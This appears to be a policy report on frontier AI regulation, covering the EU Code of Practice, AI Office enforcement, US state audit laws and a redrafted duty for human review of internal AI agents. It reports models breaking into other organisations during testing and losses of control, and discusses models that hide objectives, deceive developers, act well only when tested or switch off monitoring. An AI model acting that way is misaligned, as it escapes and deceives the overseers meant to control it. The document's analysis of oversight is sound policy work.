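| It must justify treating the risks as acceptable | How much risk it accepts |

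METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the July breach, publishes a template with sample tiers and tells developers that the code does not prescribe the wording and that they can change it.

Suppose two developers use the same 100 hacking tasks to define a tier at which a model needs extra safeguards.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tier begins at | 50 tasks solved | 70 tasks solved |
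| Safety margin | 5 tasks | 5 tasks |
| Extra safeguards needed from | 45 tasks solved | 65 tasks solved |
| A model that solves 46 tasks | Needs the safeguards | Doesn't need them |

An inspector could check whether each company had followed its own tiers, but Measure 4.1 contains no figure she could use to decide whether 50 or 70 is the right starting point. To reject developer B's choice, she would need her own evidence of how dangerous a model is when it solves 46 tasks.

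The measure is still stricter than California's SB 53, which lets a company describe its thresholds in terms that nobody can test. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, an article in AI Frontiers, argues that developers who define their tiers in advance have less discretion when a release is near. This helps because commercial pressure is probably greatest just before a launch.

### What "appropriate" leaves open

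The word "appropriate" appears throughout the safety chapter. Commitment 5, for example, requires "appropriate safety mitigations". OpenAI repeats this vague phrase as its own promise in the framework it wrote for California and the EU.

The chapter makes "appropriate" more specific by often requiring measures to be at least state of the art. The code defines that term as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR, 2025). This stops a developer from defending a weak safeguard by showing that its competitors use the same one. But an inspector can't easily identify the forefront of a field in which companies keep much of their best work secret.

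The European Commission has started to publish more detailed interpretations of the code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) deals with Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The code requires "appropriate" resources for these people, including staff, money, information and computing power. The report draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a checklist for dividing up the responsibilities. It appeared in October 2026, more than fifteen months after the code.

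### Signing and refusing to sign

Signing the code does not prove that a developer complies with the Act. Article 55 lets developers rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but only the standard would create a legal presumption that they comply. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm AKD, lists less administrative work and more legal certainty as the benefits of signing.

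Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the code's signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In July 2025, xAI agreed to sign only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

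Developers that don't sign must still obey Articles 53 and 55, and they have to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the code's and explain any gaps. They can also expect more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects developers to sign the code or comply with its three chapters in another way.

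### The dispute over the drafts

The experts published three drafts before the final code. Companies complained that the drafts exceeded the law, and the first one did in at least one respect. The Decoder reported that it required developers to notify the EU two weeks before they began training a model with systemic risk. The Act gives them two weeks from when the model reaches the computing threshold, or from when they know that it will. The final chapter is based on the Act's deadline.

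The final code still goes further than the Act on outside evaluation. The Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, while the code normally requires an independent evaluator. A developer can avoid this if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article. Kaplan's complaint therefore had some basis. It would matter little if the code were purely voluntary, but the Commission also uses the code to judge companies that refused to sign it.

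Civil-society groups objected that the experts had weakened the code. The third draft, of March 2025, made large-scale discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights optional for developers to consider, although the Act counts harm to fundamental rights among the systemic risks. CDT Europe, a digital-rights group, opposed the change, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. The final chapter partly reversed it by requiring developers to consider fundamental rights when they look for risks, but developers need measurable tiers only for the four specified risks.

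The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also left out key performance indicators, which measure whether a company has met a commitment, and said not to expect any in the final version. This was a serious loss for outsiders trying to check compliance. The number of safety commitments also fell, from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final code, but this is weaker evidence because the experts merged some of them.

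### The AI Office's powers and staff

| Question | Article 55 and the code |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | The developer of a model with systemic risk |
| On what trigger? | Putting the model on the EU market; how far the duties reach into earlier testing is disputed |
| What must it do or achieve? | Assess and mitigate systemic risks, through the code or by other adequate means |
| What evidence remains? | For signatories, a framework and a report on each model |
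| Who checks it, and with what access? | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test the model |
| What follows from failure? | An order to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, or a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Lawfare notes that the AI Office can commission independent evaluations with access to a model's source code. But providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance.

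Under the code, the public sees less than it does in California. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. An outside group would find it harder to make an accusation like the Midas Project's against OpenAI, so more depends on the AI Office reading the full documents closely.

The AI Office has few people to enforce these rules. In June 2026, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the Office and can alert it to systemic risks. In July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before it gained full powers (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission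 counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). It announced the panel's appointment on 1 June 2026, with only two months of that year left (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*).

The 2026 amendment made the AI Office the sole supervisor of many developers' own products. This adds to the office's work, but it also lets the office trace a fault from a model into a product such as the developer's chatbot. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office will also receive serious-incident reports from those developers and can recover its costs when it establishes a violation. That may help with the budget, but only after the staff have built a successful case.

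### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers if these fail, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to do so. Developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Euractiv reports that a company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

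In September, a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about their models' break-ins at other organisations. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). By late November, it had asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

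Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). But four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the questions were specific. The Future Society and two other organisations raised a more basic problem in an open letter in November. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office has the legal power to run such tests, but the work it has publicly described so far consists mostly of written questions.

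### Testing before release

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Because the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during testing, lawyers doubt that the AI Office can punish either company for them.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's preamble gives this view some support, because under it developers are expected to evaluate a model before first putting it on the market. That expectation would mean little if the Act covered nothing before release. But the AI Office might be able to enforce it only for models that a company later releases, which would exclude an experimental model that escapes and never reaches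 a customer.

The code's signatories have promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They have also promised to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. Unlike California's law, the code doesn't require them to establish deception or a greater risk of catastrophe first. Both promises are well suited to the July breach, but a voluntary code can't extend the scope of the AI Act.

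Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. If it opens proceedings, it will probably have to show that the Act covers the tests before it can argue about whether the companies' safeguards were "appropriate".

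## Drafting enforceable requirements for frontier developers

When a law requires a developer's safeguards to be "appropriate", the legislature leaves an official to decide what counts as appropriate. Legislators who want to settle more of this in advance can require the developer to take a specific action, achieve a specific result, or run a management process.

### Acts, results and processes

Coglianese and Lazer call these technology-based, performance-based and management-based regulation in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). The table applies them to a burger factory and to a developer that uses AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions on their own).

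| Form | Burger factory | AI developer | What an inspector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Cook every burger to 71°C | Have a person approve any change an agent makes to security settings | A record that the company did it |
| Result | Keep Salmonella below a set share of samples | Have reviewers catch a set share of planted faults | A reliable measurement |
| Process | Find the hazards, set limits, monitor them and keep records | Write a safety framework and follow it | Enough expertise to judge the plan |

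Requiring a specific act works when the legislature knows what prevents the harm and the same act suits every company. Requiring a result, such as a maximum stopping distance for cars, works when somebody can measure it. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that requiring a process can be effective when companies differ and regulators would struggle to monitor results. They also warn that this approach involves regulators in several stages of a company's work, and that people disagree about what good management is.

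Nobody can yet measure well how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe, which helps explain why California and the EU both rely on safety frameworks. Differences between companies are a weaker reason for relying on them. Frontier developers are few and train broadly similar models, so a common rule is more likely to suit them than to suit thousands of food factories.

### What food regulators learned

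American food regulators began requiring a management process called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points) for seafood in 1995 and for meat and poultry in 1996. A factory lists what could make its food unsafe and finds the steps where it can prevent this. It then sets a limit for each step, such as a cooking temperature, and records whether it stayed within the limit. Although the factory writes the plan, an inspector can compare the temperature log with the limit.

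Regulators still had to enforce the plans. *Management-Based Regulation* cites two reports by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress. The 2001 report concluded that federal oversight of seafood did not sufficiently protect consumers, and the 2002 report called for better oversight and enforcement of the rules for meat and poultry.

For meat, the Department of Agriculture required plants to follow the process and also to meet a limit on Salmonella, which it checked by testing samples. Supreme Beef, a Texas company, failed the tests repeatedly, and the department moved to withdraw its inspectors, without whom the plant could not operate. The company sued. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled for Supreme Beef because the statute allowed the department to act only against insanitary conditions in a plant, and the Salmonella might have been in the meat when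 it arrived.

The department found Salmonella less often in its tests after the 1996 rule, but the plans and the tests began together, so it is hard to know how much each contributed. AI legislators can still learn from this history that a required plan needs inspectors who read it critically, and that an agency expected to enforce a result needs clear statutory authority to do so.

A good AI duty will probably combine required acts, results and processes. Legislators can require an act where they know one that helps, such as keeping logs, and a result where somebody can measure it. For everything else, they can require a process until measurement improves.

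### One principle redrafted

Suppose a bill says, "Developers shall ensure effective human oversight of AI agents used internally." This sentence specifies who must act and roughly when, but it does not answer the other four questions. The version below answers all six, using illustrative figures.

| Question | Redrafted duty |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | A large frontier developer, through a senior manager whom it names to the regulator |
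| On what trigger? | Letting an agent inside the company change security or monitoring settings, copy model weights, edit the code that trains or tests models, or connect to another organisation's systems |
| What must it do or achieve? | Have a trained reviewer approve each of these actions before it happens. In every quarter, reviewers must catch at least 80 per cent of 200 planted faults and block no more than 10 per cent of harmless requests |
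| What evidence remains? | A log of each request, what the reviewer saw, how long she took and what she decided, and a record of every planted fault, all kept for five years |
| Who checks it, and with what access? | An evaluator appointed by the regulator, who chooses the faults, plants them without warning, reads the logs and can question reviewers |
| What follows from failure? | The developer reports the failure within 72 hours, and its agents may not take the listed actions until its reviewers pass a new test. Fines apply if it hides a result, tampers with a test or ignores the suspension |

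A planted fault might be a request that looks like a routine software update but would also switch off an alarm. The system would block the request even if the reviewer approved it.

The duty covers only listed actions because an agent can take thousands of steps a day, and people who have to approve everything soon stop reading. But an agent might do harm through a series of unlisted steps. The regulator therefore needs the power to extend the list, and the developer needs another way to monitor actions that are not on it.

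Internal use triggers the requirement, which avoids the argument lawyers are now having in the EU over whether the law applies before a model's release. The limit on blocked requests matters because a reviewer could otherwise catch all 200 faults by rejecting everything.

A failed test leads to a suspension rather than a fine, because a large fine for a low score would give the developer a strong reason to press for easier faults. A suspension also costs money, but the developer can end it by improving its review.

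### What a floor of 80 per cent means

This draft still doesn't say whether the 80 per cent threshold applies to the reviewers' test score or to their long-run catch rate. Suppose they catch 171 of the 200 faults, which is 85.5 per cent. With another 200 faults of the same kind, they would probably score a little higher or lower by chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which is the range of long-run catch rates reasonably compatible with the score, runs from 79.9 to 89.8 per cent. The developer could argue that it passed because 85.5 is above 80, and the regulator could reply that the long-run rate may be below 80.

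*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) offers a way to settle this by treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. If the law presumes that the developer complies, the regulator must show that the true rate is below 80 per cent, and a score of 149 is enough to pass. If only the estimate counts, the developer needs 160. If the developer must show that the true rate is at least 80 per cent, the lower end of the interval must reach that level. This requires a score of 172, so the team with 171 fails by one fault.

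| Reviewers' true catch rate | Chance of scoring at least 149 | Chance of scoring at least 160 | Chance of scoring at least 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 per cent | 60 per cent | 6 per cent | Under 1 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 98 per cent | 54 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 85 per cent | Nearly 100 per cent | 98 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 90 per cent | Nearly 100 per cent | Nearly 100 per cent | 97 per cent |

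For actions that could let a model escape or disable its monitoring, the lower end is the better choice, because the developer controls the review and can improve it. But a team with a true rate of 85 per cent would then fail about six times in ten. The law could let a developer choose a larger test beforehand. With 800 faults, the same team would pass more than 95 per cent of the time. The developer should not be able to add faults after seeing a bad score, or to repeat the test until it passes by chance.

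The choice of formula can also change the result. The 79.9 per cent figure comes from a common method called Agresti–Coull. The simplest textbook formula gives 80.6 per cent, which would turn the failure into a pass. Regulators can avoid disputes over the formula by publishing the passing score for each size of test.

If agents made 50 dangerous requests in a year and reviewers caught 80 per cent of them, 10 would get through. The arithmetic doesn't establish that this is safe enough, so legislators have to decide whether to tolerate it or also require a safeguard that doesn't depend on reviewers.

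### Illinois's independent audits

Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Every year the developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the state's act and assess its internal controls. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* counts the computing power used to train a model and to modify it later, so a developer can't stay below the computing threshold by splitting the work into stages.

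The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill on AI auditors, also describes the Illinois audits. Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need. Their report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviation, and disclose the auditors' methods and conflicts of interest. The state's attorney general and emergency agency can read the report, and the public gets a high-level summary.

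Illinois's yearly audits address a large gap in California's SB 53, under which nobody routinely checks whether a company follows its framework. An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required yearly audits, but legislators removed them. How much an Illinois auditor can check will still depend on how the developer writes its framework. If the framework promises "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor can do little more than confirm that the company considered some.

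Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which assumes such standards exist for AI. Four business groups told California's legislators that the field was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures. They were opposing an audit bill, so they had a reason to stress this, but New York's experience with bias audits suggests they were largely right. In *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Johnson (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

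California began with auditors in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed laws creating a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). These organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. But the framework is voluntary, as Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* explains.

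### Auditors' pay and access

Cen and Alur call an auditor "external" if the organisation under audit hires it and "third-party" if it doesn't. By that definition, Illinois's independent third parties are external auditors. An auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to avoid upsetting the client, even if the conflict of interest is disclosed.

Anthropic has proposed paying evaluators from government funds or a shared pool, so that they don't depend on any one developer. The idea is sound, though Anthropic would itself be subject to these evaluations. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that large developers will pay proportional fees to cover the cost of administering the Illinois act. A legislature could use a similar fee to pay auditors and let the regulator assign them.

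Under a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, developers would still hire the auditors, and would have to do so twice a year, but a federal centre would license the auditors and could suspend or revoke their licences. This would give auditors a reason not to be too lenient, provided the centre checks their work.

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor needs at least *black-box access*, the ability to send a system chosen inputs and see the outputs. This exposes little about how the system works and lets the auditor use the same test on different models, but it can't show what a developer intended or whether the developer follows good practice. For the redrafted duty, the evaluator also needs access to the reviewers' queue and logs, because the test measures the reviewers as well as the software.

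Anthropic's proposal goes further in some respects. Evaluators would see unredacted risk reports, use the developer's most capable models and publish a review stating any disagreements with the company's conclusions. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish their concerns, including about how the company treated them. The freedom to report on their treatment matters because OpenAI limited what outside investigators could examine after the July breach.

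### The December 2026 proposal for embedded evaluators

On 7 December 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would put evaluators inside the largest AI companies. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes the bill as a way to strengthen SB 53. Legislators may change or reject AB 1.

Under AB 1, the state would assign evaluators to work at large frontier developers, so a developer could not choose a lenient one. The bill defines these developers as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. SB 53 defines them by revenue instead, so AB 1 could reach a company that spends heavily but has few customers.

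Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. The bill would also widen the definition of a reportable incident to cover the summer's losses of control, cut the reporting deadline to 24 hours, and require a report within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. California's emergency services office could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it.

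Embedded evaluators could see things that a yearly audit would miss, such as a team disabling a monitor for a week. They could also more easily plant test faults without warning. But people who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their outlook, and some may hope for a job there. The state could reduce this risk by rotating evaluators between companies and limiting how soon they can take a job at one they have assessed.

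AB 1 was one of more than a dozen AI bills that California legislators introduced at the start of the session, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). Governor Newsom and his successor, Xavier Becerra, have both said they support new measures, though that doesn't commit either of them to AB 1.

### What tests of behaviour cannot verify

Evaluators with full access would still face a technical limit. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that AI laws increasingly call for evidence that tests of a model's behaviour can't provide, such as evidence that the model has no hidden objective.

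Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 uses. An evaluator who runs 3,000 tests has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. This assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If it can recognise tests and behaves well in them, the evaluator will see no harm however many tests they run, and the results will look the same as those of a model with no hidden objective.

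| Claim | Can tests of behaviour support it? |
|---|---|
| The model can do a dangerous task | Yes, because one success proves it |
| Its error rates for different groups stay within a limit | Usually |
| It has no hidden objective | No |
| It does not deceive its developer | No |

For the last two claims, Seth and Sankarapu want evidence from inside the model. One method uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for patterns in a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. The study used constructed scenarios, and its researchers had access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators usually lack. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods cannot yet verify the claims on their own.

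The paper's logic is sound, but current laws require less than its title suggests. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it assesses the risk of losing control of a model, which it can do without proving that the risk is absent. Officials or the public may mistake a good test result for that proof.

Seth and Sankarapu recommend that legal texts limit the weight given to behavioural evidence. The redrafted duty could state that a passing score shows only how well reviewers caught the faults planted in that test. A real agent trying to deceive its reviewers might hide its actions better than the evaluator hides the planted faults, so reviewers could catch well under 80 per cent of real sabotage. Evaluators who were allowed to use probes could compare the results with the behavioural evidence, and the law could require more evidence from probes as the methods improve.

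### Keeping the details current

Legislators can keep the duty in the statute and let an agency write the details that will become outdated fastest. For the redrafted duty, the statute would set the approval requirement, the minimum catch rate and the evaluator's access. The agency would update the list of actions and the types of fault. The statute should expressly authorize the agency to enforce these details, which would reduce the risk of another ruling like Supreme Beef.

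A second California bill from December 2026 would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers may devote to having AI build better AI, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). It would delegate quarterly adjustments of the limits to the state's emergency services office. Quarterly adjustments suit a field that changes quickly, but they also give companies four chances a year to lobby for looser limits.

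Delegation can hide important decisions from the public. The California Chamber of Commerce fairly objected that a June draft of SB 813 didn't specify whether a new standards commission would have to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure, with public comment and review by the courts. An agency could use the full procedure for ordinary changes and a quicker one for emergencies, with emergency rules expiring after six months unless the agency confirms them.

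The draft would also have required the commission to review its standards at least once a year. A review deadline is useful only if missing it has consequences. The statute could require the agency to publish the evidence for keeping each rule, and let a court order the review if the agency fails to do it.

A law also needs a default in case the details are late, as the EU's technical standards for high-risk AI were. The Commission's common specifications were no help because somebody still had to write them, so legislators should put the default in the statute from the start. For example:

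> If the agency has not published its list of fault types by 1 January 2028, evaluators shall use the list in the schedule to this act until it does.

The schedule could contain a dozen fault types drawn from known incidents, such as an agent disabling an alert or using stolen credentials. It would be cruder than the agency's list, but evaluators could use it on the first day.

The strictness of a default also affects whether companies want the agency to finish its guidance. They have a reason to slow the drafting if the default is easier than the guidance they expect, and a reason to help if it is somewhat stricter. A default that nobody can meet would only create pressure to postpone the whole law.

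### Objections to detailed duties

The best objection to detailed requirements is that, written too early, they may lock in the wrong practice. If agents become so capable that reviewers can't follow their work, human approval could turn out to be a poor safeguard, and a law that required it would waste money and create false confidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) warns that California's early choices, including how detailed frameworks must be, will shape its management of AI risks for years. Rulemaking answers only part of this objection. The law could also accept another method in place of human approval, such as an automated monitor, if the developer showed that it caught at least as many of the same planted faults without blocking more harmless requests.

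Companies may also tune their reviewers to the test, as they can tune chatbots to China's question banks. Reviewers might learn that planted faults arrive on Mondays or always contain the same kind of mistake. The evaluator can make this harder by spreading the faults over the quarter and regularly adding new kinds. But the evaluator can't plant a kind of fault that nobody has imagined, which is a reason to keep the broader management duty alongside the test.

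A small agency may be unable to do the checking. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven commissioners could have the expertise to set standards for health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other use of AI. This objection is weaker for a narrow duty on a few developers. If five developers each faced 200 planted faults a quarter, evaluators would need 4,000 faults a year. At an hour each, this would take slightly more than two full-time specialists, plus time to analyse the results. Fees could pay for the specialists. Recruiting them would be harder, because AI companies want the same people and can pay much more.

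Companies will object that logs and test results reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. These risks justify restricting access to the records but are a weak reason not to keep them. The evaluator could read them on the company's premises, the regulator could receive the full findings, and the public could see the catch rate, the number of faults and any suspension. Illinois similarly separates a full report from a public summary. The law should let the regulator overrule redactions, because a company could otherwise label an embarrassing result a secret.

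In the United States, a company may also argue that a reporting duty violates its right to free speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated that right by making social-media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and other disputed content. A developer could make a similar argument against a duty to publish its opinion of how dangerous its models are. A duty to report how many planted faults its reviewers caught is much closer to ordinary factual record-keeping, especially if the figure goes to a regulator. Courts have not settled how far the ruling extends to AI safety, but a specific duty to report facts is probably easier to defend than a broad duty to discuss risk.
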